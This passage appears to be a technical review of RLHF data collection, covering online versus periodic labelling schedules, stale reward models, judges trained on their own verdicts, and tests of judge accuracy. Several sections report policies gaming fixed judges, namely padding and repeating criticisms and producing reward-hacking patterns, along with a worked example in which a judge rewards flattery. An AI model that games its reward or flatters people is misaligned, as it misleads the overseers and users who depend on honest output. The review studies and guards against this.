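How often to collect new responses is a separate choice. Researchers tend to label in large batches because updating a language model is expensive, as *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) notes. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, compared several schedules using a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model.

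The simulated judge is a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It computes the probability that a person would prefer each response, then picks one at random according to those probabilities, so its labels are noisy like people's. Training uses 200,000 prompts, each for one comparison, in batches of 64. The main measure is the average probability that the judge prefers the trained policy's response to the supervised model's on 1,000 other prompts.

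| Schedule | Policy that writes the pairs | Reward model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Supervised model throughout | Fitted once to all choices | Trained once, after labelling ends |
| Periodic | Latest policy, replaced every 400 batches | Restarted and fitted to all choices so far | Restarted from the supervised model |
| Online | Current policy, updated after every batch | Updated on each batch | Updated after each batch, never restarted |

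A period of 400 batches contains 25,600 choices, so 200,000 choices allow seven full periods. The periodic schedule refits the reward model to all the choices collected so far each time, so it processes about four times as many pairs as a single fit would. Asghari and colleagues report that shorter periods work better but require training more models from scratch.

The online schedule avoids that drawback by following neither of Wolf and colleagues' recommendations. The policy never restarts, and there is no pooled dataset on which to refit the reward model. The reward model takes a step on each new batch, and older comparisons matter only through their lasting effect on its parameters.

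Earlier online algorithms trained this way collapsed after a certain number of batches. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier checkpoint can limit the damage, but both gave worse results than the team's solution, which they call an *affirmative nudge*. When the policy trains on a response y paired with y′, the strength of the update is

$$p(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12+\epsilon$$

where p is the reward model's estimate of the probability that y wins and ε is the nudge, a small positive number. Each pair enters the update in both orders. If p is 0.7 and there is no nudge, training pushes the likely winner up with strength 0.2 and the likely loser down with strength 0.2. With ε = 0.05 (an illustrative value), the strengths become 0.25 up and 0.15 down.

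The nudge probably works by keeping probability on the kinds of response the policy samples. Like DPO, the balanced update can lower both responses' probabilities and move the lost probability to text that nobody has judged. If the samples came from the full policy, adding a constant to every signal would change nothing on average. But the method samples only from the five most probable tokens at each position, so the constant shifts probability towards those tokens.

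### How much of the saving comes from freshness

At the same number of choices, periodic and online training both did much better than offline training. Periodic versus offline training is the cleaner test of freshness because the two use the same kinds of model and update rule, restart from the same parameters and train on equally many choices. The main difference is that later policies generated some of the pairs used in periodic training. Unlike Wolf and colleagues' experiment, it also compares several smaller rounds with a single large round from the supervised model.

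Online training differs from offline training in more than the age of the responses. For each prompt, it samples 16 responses and includes the highest- and lowest-scoring ones in the policy update, while offline training uses two random ones. It also adds the nudge and trains the policy on extra unlabeled prompts. Any of these differences could contribute to its advantage.

The best method, *information-directed exploration*, also chooses which two of the 16 responses to have judged. Alongside the main reward model, the team trains 100 small networks to predict each choice, and the method selects the pair on which their predictions vary most. If half the networks give a response a 90% chance of winning and half give it 10%, the variance is 0.16 and a label is informative. If they all predict a 50% toss-up, the variance is zero. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, the least informative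 pair was "Positive." against "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" against "Neutral."

With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched offline training with 200,000. Part of that reduction must come from the selection of pairs. According to The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the work, periodic and plain online training helped but did not close the gap to the best method. The periodic schedule can't explain any reduction at 20,000 choices, because the supervised model writes every pair until the schedule reaches 25,600.

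Choosing which comparisons to collect also helps when no response is fresh. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) kept the language model fixed and used a reward model's uncertainty to choose comparisons, and they reached high performance with far fewer of them. The tenfold saving is therefore an upper limit on what freshness contributed, and the actual contribution was probably much smaller.

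Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices with their best method would match a billion offline, a 1,000-fold saving. They get this figure by extending fitted curves of the form

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

where w is the win rate, n is the number of choices, and a and b are constants fitted to each method. The offline curve has to extend 5,000 times beyond the data. Taking their headline figures at face value, b is about 2.2 times as large for the best method as for offline training. If the true ratio were 1.8, the same calculation would give a saving of about 230-fold. The formula also assumes that the win rate keeps rising towards 100%, with no plateau or decline, and all the choices come from one simulated judge. The measured tenfold saving is solid for that judge, but the 1,000-fold figure is a guess about a range that nobody has tested.

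### Dividing a label budget

None of these experiments varied how a fixed number of human labels is divided between rounds. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports an early experiment in which an agent learned to build towers over two rounds of feedback, but it leaves open how best to interleave collection and training. The following rule is an inference from the evidence above and from the coverage theory in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*.

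In that theory, n pairs from a policy with coverage C are worth n/C pairs from the ideal policy, and C shrinks as the policy approaches its target. The table applies the earlier example, with a starting distance of 3, to several ways of dividing 4,800 labels. The last column assumes that information adds up across rounds.

| Labels per round | Final distance, newest round only | Final distance, all rounds pooled |
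|---|---|---|
| 4,800 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1,600, three times | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| 800, six times | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| 800, 800, 3,200 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| 50, 50, 4,700 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Moving from one round to three makes by far the largest difference. Small early rounds leave more labels for samples from an improved policy, but if they are too small, the policy hardly improves before the large final batch is sampled from it. Pooling comparisons across rounds matters most when there are many small rounds. The exact numbers depend on a starting distance that no developer knows, and the theory leaves out overoptimization.

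A reasonable default is therefore to collect comparisons in three or four rounds and train on all of them together, with about a sixth of the labels in each of the first two rounds and the rest later. The first round should be larger if its reward model barely beats chance on held-out pairs. Wolf and colleagues' results give little reason to plan more than four rounds if each one involves full retraining. Smaller, more frequent batches make sense when updates are continuous and take little compute, with a safeguard against collapse. Old comparisons should be discarded only if people would now judge them differently.

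The developer can also use each new batch to decide whether to pay for another. Before training on the batch, the developer sets aside about 500 pairs and measures the old reward model's accuracy on them, then measures accuracy on the same pairs after refitting the model on the rest. With 500 pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points. A rise from 57% to 72%, like the one for Meta's October batch, means that the reward model learned a great deal from the new labels and that another round is probably worthwhile.

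The old model's accuracy alone would be misleading, because better responses can be harder to tell apart. Bai, Jones and colleagues trained their final reward model on all their data, and it scored 74% on pairs from the earliest models but only 67% on pairs from the RLHF policies.

The pairs set aside should each have several labels. In a separate test, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge every pair. Training a reward model raised its accuracy from 66.8% to about 71% on pairs where all three agreed, but hardly changed it when one randomly chosen annotator supplied the test labels. A single label per pair was enough for training.

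## Fresh responses scored by an old judge

Online DPO with a fixed reward model samples new responses during training but scores them with a judge that is never updated. Over many rounds of training, an outdated judge can do more harm than outdated responses, because training reinforces the behaviour that the judge wrongly scores highly.

### What fresh responses repair

*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) used four tasks in which a formula or program defines the true reward. In one task, the reward is the number of different nouns in a short text, and in another it is the number of words from a list of 30. A third rewards text to which a larger language model assigns a higher probability than a smaller one does. The last penalises errors in the working of an arithmetic problem, so its best score is zero. Unlike a gold reward model, these measures stay valid however far the policy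 drifts.

All three methods in the table started from the same number of comparisons, 50,000, collected before training. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Nouns | Listed words | Likelihood gap | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the fixed pairs | 12 | 6.9 | 0.08 | −17.1 |
| PPO with a fixed reward model | 24.9 | 6.7 | −0.20 | −13.2 |
| Online DPO with a fixed reward model | 33.2 | 7.8 | 0.22 | −3.5 |

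With the same loss and no extra gold labels, online DPO beat ordinary DPO on every task. Fresh responses remove the mismatch between the training pairs and the policy's own outputs.

The judge's errors remain, and they grew during these runs. On most tasks, the fixed reward model agreed less and less often with the true reward on the policy's current responses. At some points its accuracy was about 50%, no better than chance. Tang and colleagues' proxy judge also lost accuracy as their policy changed.

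At the start of DPO training, correct and incorrect verdicts on the same pair produce equal and opposite updates. If the judge is right with probability a and its errors are random, the average update is 2a − 1 times the update from a perfect judge. This factor is 0.70 at 85% accuracy, 0.24 at 62% and zero at 50%. Consistent errors are worse than random ones because they push the policy in a particular wrong direction.

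Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, report a case where fresh responses scored by an old judge did worse than old responses. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on human comparisons and used it as an annotator for a 3-billion-parameter policy. Their method gives more weight to pairs the annotator is more confident about. The table shows how often a separate reward model scored the trained policy's response above the supervised model's.

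| Judge and pairs | Anthropic's dialogue data | TL;DR summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Small annotator, existing pairs | 61.3% | 56.6% |
| Small annotator, pairs from the current policy | 55.1% | 46.2% |
| Another reward model of the same size, pairs from the current policy | 85.3% | 66.9% |

Afzali and colleagues conclude that the annotator could not reliably judge the new responses. These numbers measure the final policy, not the annotator's accuracy, so they support that explanation only indirectly. The offline figures may also be wrong. They are identical to the paper's results for a different model, OPT-13B, while the paper's main results list 73.3% and 62.7% for the three-billion-parameter policy. If the main results are correct, the loss from going online was larger.

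The reward model in the last row complicates the explanation, because it was also fixed but worked well. A fixed judge can evidently remain useful if its training prepared it for the responses it will score. Confidence did not help identify the annotator's errors. Removing the confidence weights left its online results about the same, at 56.3% and 44.1%.

### Inferring labels from current responses

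New human labels are expensive, so several methods update the judge using unlabelled responses from the current policy. These responses show what the policy now writes, but any information about which ones people prefer has to come from elsewhere.

Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, infer preferences from how often the policy gives each answer. Their method first runs ordinary RLHF, then samples ten responses per instruction from the trained policy. It groups responses with the same meaning by checking whether each implies the other. If the largest group holds a large enough share of the ten, the method creates an artificial comparison. The winner is the response in that group that the reward model scores highest, and the loser is a random response from outside the group. The method then trains a new reward model on these comparisons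 together with the human ones, and uses it to train a new policy, starting again from the supervised model.

The experiments used LLaMA-7B, 10,000 labelled comparisons and 20,000 unlabelled instructions. Against a fixed rival model, the simulated win rate rose from 46.8% with PPO to 50.2% with the method, and the human win rate rose from 55.1% to 57.4%. With 805 test instructions, the difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so neither gain is conclusive alone. The method also did better than PPO on two smaller test sets.

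The artificial labels rest on the assumption that the most common answer is the best one. This is reasonable for factual questions, where correct answers agree and mistakes vary. The labels give little information about style, since a concise answer and a padded one with the same meaning fall into the same group.

The assumption is also weakest where the old judge's errors have already shaped the policy. Suppose the reward model scores a false claim too highly, and training on those scores makes the policy produce the claim in eight responses out of ten. Those eight responses now form the largest group, so the method labels the claim as preferred, which turns the judge's original mistake into a new training label.

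A second version of the method treats two responses to the same instruction as two views of the same content and trains the reward model to represent what they share, without creating any labels. This raised the simulated win rate to 49.1%. However, a reward model needs to detect the difference in quality between two responses, and only the human comparisons stop this training from discarding that difference.

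### Making old and new responses look alike

Wu and Choudhury's method, DIAL, transfers old labels differently. It trains a reward model on labelled comparisons from one domain and also uses unlabelled text from another. An added component, the *critic*, learns to tell the two domains apart from the reward model's internal representation of each text, while the reward model learns representations that the critic cannot tell apart. The hope is that features which predict preferences in the labelled domain will then predict them in the other.

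DIAL recovered part of the accuracy lost in moving from formal text to untidy Reddit answers:

| Forum | Formal labels only | DIAL | Labels on the untidy text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advice | 71% | 76% | 77% |
| Science | 63% | 65% | 67% |
| Simple explanations | 67% | 70% | 74% |

It recovered much less in the harder move from short arguments to long essays. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.52 to 0.58, while a model trained on essay ratings reached 0.86. None of the tests involved a policy that changed during training.

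Even if a model represents two sets of text alike, people may judge them differently. In the example where x measures detail, labellers preferred x = 1 to x = 0 in the old pairs and x = 3 to x = 4 in the new ones. A model can match the two sets perfectly by representing 3 like 0 and 4 like 1, in which case it wrongly prefers 4, or by representing 3 like 1 and 4 like 0, in which case it correctly prefers 3. We can't tell which match is correct from unlabelled responses alone.

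Policy training adds another difficulty because it is supposed to make later responses better. DIAL computes the reward directly from the matched representations, so a perfect match would give old and new responses the same average score even if training had improved the policy.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes feeding the policy's internal activations into the reward model so that it can adapt as the policy changes, without full retraining. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) trains the reward model on groups of current responses without outside labels. Both methods may help a reward model apply its earlier training to new text, but neither adds human judgements of that text.

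### When a judge learns from its own verdicts

Training a judge on labels it produced itself is the riskiest way to update it. Suppose a reward model gives response A a 60% chance of beating response B, but only 30% of people prefer A. If the developer draws labels at random using the model's 60% probability, the average update is zero. If the developer always labels the likelier winner as preferred, training pushes the 60% towards 100%. By the time it reaches 95%, the model's average loss on people's real choices has risen from 0.80 to 2.11. The model's predicted winner matches its own labels throughout, so measuring that agreement would not reveal the growing error.

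A few human labels cannot correct this if the judge's own labels outnumber them. With one human label for every sixteen of the judge's, all weighted equally, the estimate settles at 96%. More than 71% of the labels on this kind of pair would have to be human to reverse the verdict. If the judge trained only on the human labels, it would settle at the correct 30%, apart from sampling error, however few there were.

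*D2PO* follows this principle by training the judge only on gold labels, while the judge labels many pairs to train the policy. Singhal and colleagues also tested a version in which the policy acted as its own judge and so learned from both kinds of label. This version failed to converge on the noun and arithmetic tasks and did poorly on the listed words, though it was the best version on the likelihood task. A separate judge trained with the DPO loss on gold labels did about as well as an ordinary reward model, so the damage seems to come from training the judge on its own labels rather than from the DPO loss.

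### Refreshing the judge with a few new labels

*D2PO* starts with 1,600 labelled pairs and collects between 1,000 and 4,000 more during training, depending on the task. At regular intervals, it obtains gold labels for some of the pairs that the current policy has recently written. By default it chooses the pairs with the closest scores, although random selection worked about as well. The judge trains on the new labels and then labels 16 to 32 further pairs for each gold one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already described collecting new samples and periodically retraining the reward model. *D2PO* adds a large number of labels from the judge between updates.

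The refreshed judge stayed well above chance on current responses, and its accuracy sometimes rose, while the original judge often fell behind. The original judge can't have declined only because better responses are harder to tell apart, since new labels would not have helped with that.

On the listed-words task, *D2PO* needed about 100 new gold labels to match online DPO, which used 300 gold labels and no judge. It also scored higher on the likelihood task and learned faster on the noun task, but showed no clear advantage in arithmetic. Asghari and colleagues likewise found that updating the policy directly, without a reward model, was not competitive with their online method. Training a judge lets each label help score many new pairs, provided the judge generalises correctly between labelling rounds.

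The evidence for realistic chat is weaker. With a seven-billion-parameter model and 500 new labels from GPT-4, *D2PO* improved the gold score more than the alternatives. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a different judge, Singhal and colleagues found no consistent pattern. The synthetic tasks mostly used a policy with 125 million parameters, so we can't infer from them how many labels a large model would need.

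### Reusing human judgements that still apply

Some old human feedback can provide fresh labels without new human work. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a *generative reward model*, which writes a critique of two responses before naming the better one. This model is the policy here, and its critiques change during training. A correct verdict earns a reward of 1, plus a bonus if the critique is also sound. They add the bonus because 20% to 30% of correct verdicts come with flawed critiques.

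About 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs have human critiques. For these pairs, GPT-5 mini compares the main arguments in the policy's critique with those in the human one, and a second model, MetaRM, learns to predict the resulting reward. At every step, MetaRM first trains on the policy's newest critiques of these pairs, then scores the policy's critiques of the remaining pairs.

A human critique of two responses can serve as the reference for testing any number of new critiques, because the two responses don't change. An ordinary comparison can't be reused to judge new responses, because knowing that A beats B isn't enough to determine how good a new response C is.

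In a test, training with a continually updated MetaRM and human critiques for half the pairs worked about as well as training with human critiques for all of them. A frozen MetaRM began with similar accuracy but became less accurate as training went on, and the model trained with it was worse. With parts of the work running in parallel, the whole method added 26% to the time per step for a 7-billion-parameter model and 17% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

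The comparison with the human critique is a fixed judge, and the policy learned to exploit it. When the measure rewarded covering the human's points, the policy produced far too many criticisms. After the team changed the measure to penalise irrelevant points, the policy began repeating identical criticisms during long training runs. The team then told GPT-5 mini to check for repetition. On 49 hand-labelled critiques, GPT-5 mini's measure was right 86% of the time, with a standard error of about five percentage points.

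Task outcomes can also supply new information. In *RLAnything*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) train a reward model alongside agents that use computers, play text games or write code. For the computer and game agents, the reward model judges each step three times, voting good (+1) or bad (−1) each time. The training signal for these votes is their average plus the final outcome, which is +1 for success and −1 for failure. If the task fails and the votes are +1, +1 and −1, the signal is 1/3 − 1 = −2/3, so training discourages the two positive votes even though they are the majority.

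In the text game, joint training raised the reward model's accuracy on individual steps from 47.0% to 52.4%, and to 56.4% when the system also adjusted task difficulty. The agent's success rate was 51.1% with a fixed reward model, 55.6% with joint training and 60.2% with both. But training compares the three votes on each step only with one another, so it can't correct a mistake that all three share. Task outcomes also don't measure whether people like how the agent did the task.

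### Revising the scoring rules

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) updates the rules that a judge applies instead of the judge's parameters. The judge is a fixed 27-billion-parameter model that scores responses using a combination of written criteria, checklists and penalties. Every five training steps, an AI agent examines current responses and their scores, looks for failures such as undeserved high rewards, and proposes changes to the reward system. The method tests each proposal and the existing system on the same recent responses, and keeps the existing system if no proposal is better.

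The team trained a four-billion-parameter policy on writing and role-play, and three other language models judged the results.

| Reward system | Writing score | Role-play score |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed general criteria | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| Revised criteria, fixed scoring method | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| Final revised system, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| System revised throughout | 57.0 | 65.7 |

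On writing tasks, the share of outputs with known reward-hacking patterns rose from 7.7% before training to 13.8% after training with fixed criteria, but fell to 6.5% with the revised system. Li and colleagues defined these patterns before comparing the methods and hid them from the agent that made the revisions.

The fourth row shows that the final rules worked well only when the system reached them step by step. This may be because each revision addressed what the policy was doing at the time, or because any frequent change makes a reward harder to exploit. A control with random changes of similar size would help to separate these explanations.

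The process used no new human labels. The revisions depend on what the agent has already learned about good writing, and other language models give the final scores. If the agent and the scoring models share a preference that people don't have, the revisions could reinforce it and the evaluation would not detect this.

### Checking the judge as the policy changes

A fixed judge tested on a fixed set of old pairs gets the same accuracy every time, however much the policy has changed. The test therefore needs newly labelled pairs from the current policy, and the developer should report accuracy separately for each policy version. The numbers below are hypothetical.

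| Policy that wrote the pairs | Labelled pairs | Judge's accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 2,000 | 85% | 83% to 87% |
| Version 1 | 400 | 79% | 75% to 83% |
| Version 2 | 400 | 71% | 67% to 75% |
| Version 3 (current) | 400 | 62% | 57% to 67% |

Pooling all 3,200 pairs gives an accuracy of 80%, which hides the drop from 85% to 62%. With 400 current pairs, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the drop. With only 50 pairs, the confidence interval would run from about 49% to 75%, too wide to distinguish a useless judge from a fairly good one.

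An accuracy of 62% is well above chance but can still hide a consistent error. Suppose that in 160 of the 400 pairs, exactly one response opens with flattery. The judge always scores the flattering response higher, but people reject it in 116 of those pairs. The judge is right on the other 44 and on 204 of the 240 remaining pairs, which makes 62% overall. Training on its scores would steadily increase flattery. Developers should also break accuracy down by features that have become more common, such as length, format or tone.

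Low accuracy doesn't always mean the judge is stale. If two people agree on only 60% of the current pairs, the highest possible accuracy against one person's labels ranges from 60%, if a fifth of the pairs are obvious and the rest are toss-ups, to 72%, if every pair is equally difficult. The before-and-after refitting test used to decide on another round of labels can distinguish a stale judge from disagreement between people.

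Developers can use these measurements to set a trigger for relabelling. For example, they could pause training and collect more labels whenever measured accuracy on current pairs falls below 75%. If the true accuracy were 70%, a test with 400 pairs would trigger this about 98% of the time, compared with 86% for a test with 100. If it were 80%, the false alarm rate would be about 1% with 400 pairs and 11% with 100. The right threshold depends on how often people agree and how much harm a wrong reward can do.

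Signals that are easier to collect can help developers decide when to run the test. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking score distributions, disagreement between judges, and responses with high rewards but weak independent support. It also recommends recording the version of every rubric, prompt and threshold that affects the reward, so that developers can trace a change in scores to its cause. These signals cannot replace human labels, for the same reason that ensembles cannot.

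The evidence for these recommendations is uneven. Experiments with simulated judges and rounds of human relabelling both support refreshing the judge with labels on current responses. Three of the four *D2PO* tasks support keeping the judge's own labels out of its training. Several studies found that the judge's accuracy on current responses declined, but none tested whether acting on that measurement improves the final policy. The relabelling trigger is also untested, since *D2PO* and *EvoRS* both update on fixed schedules. Li and colleagues suggest timing updates by accumulated evidence of failure, but leave this to future work.
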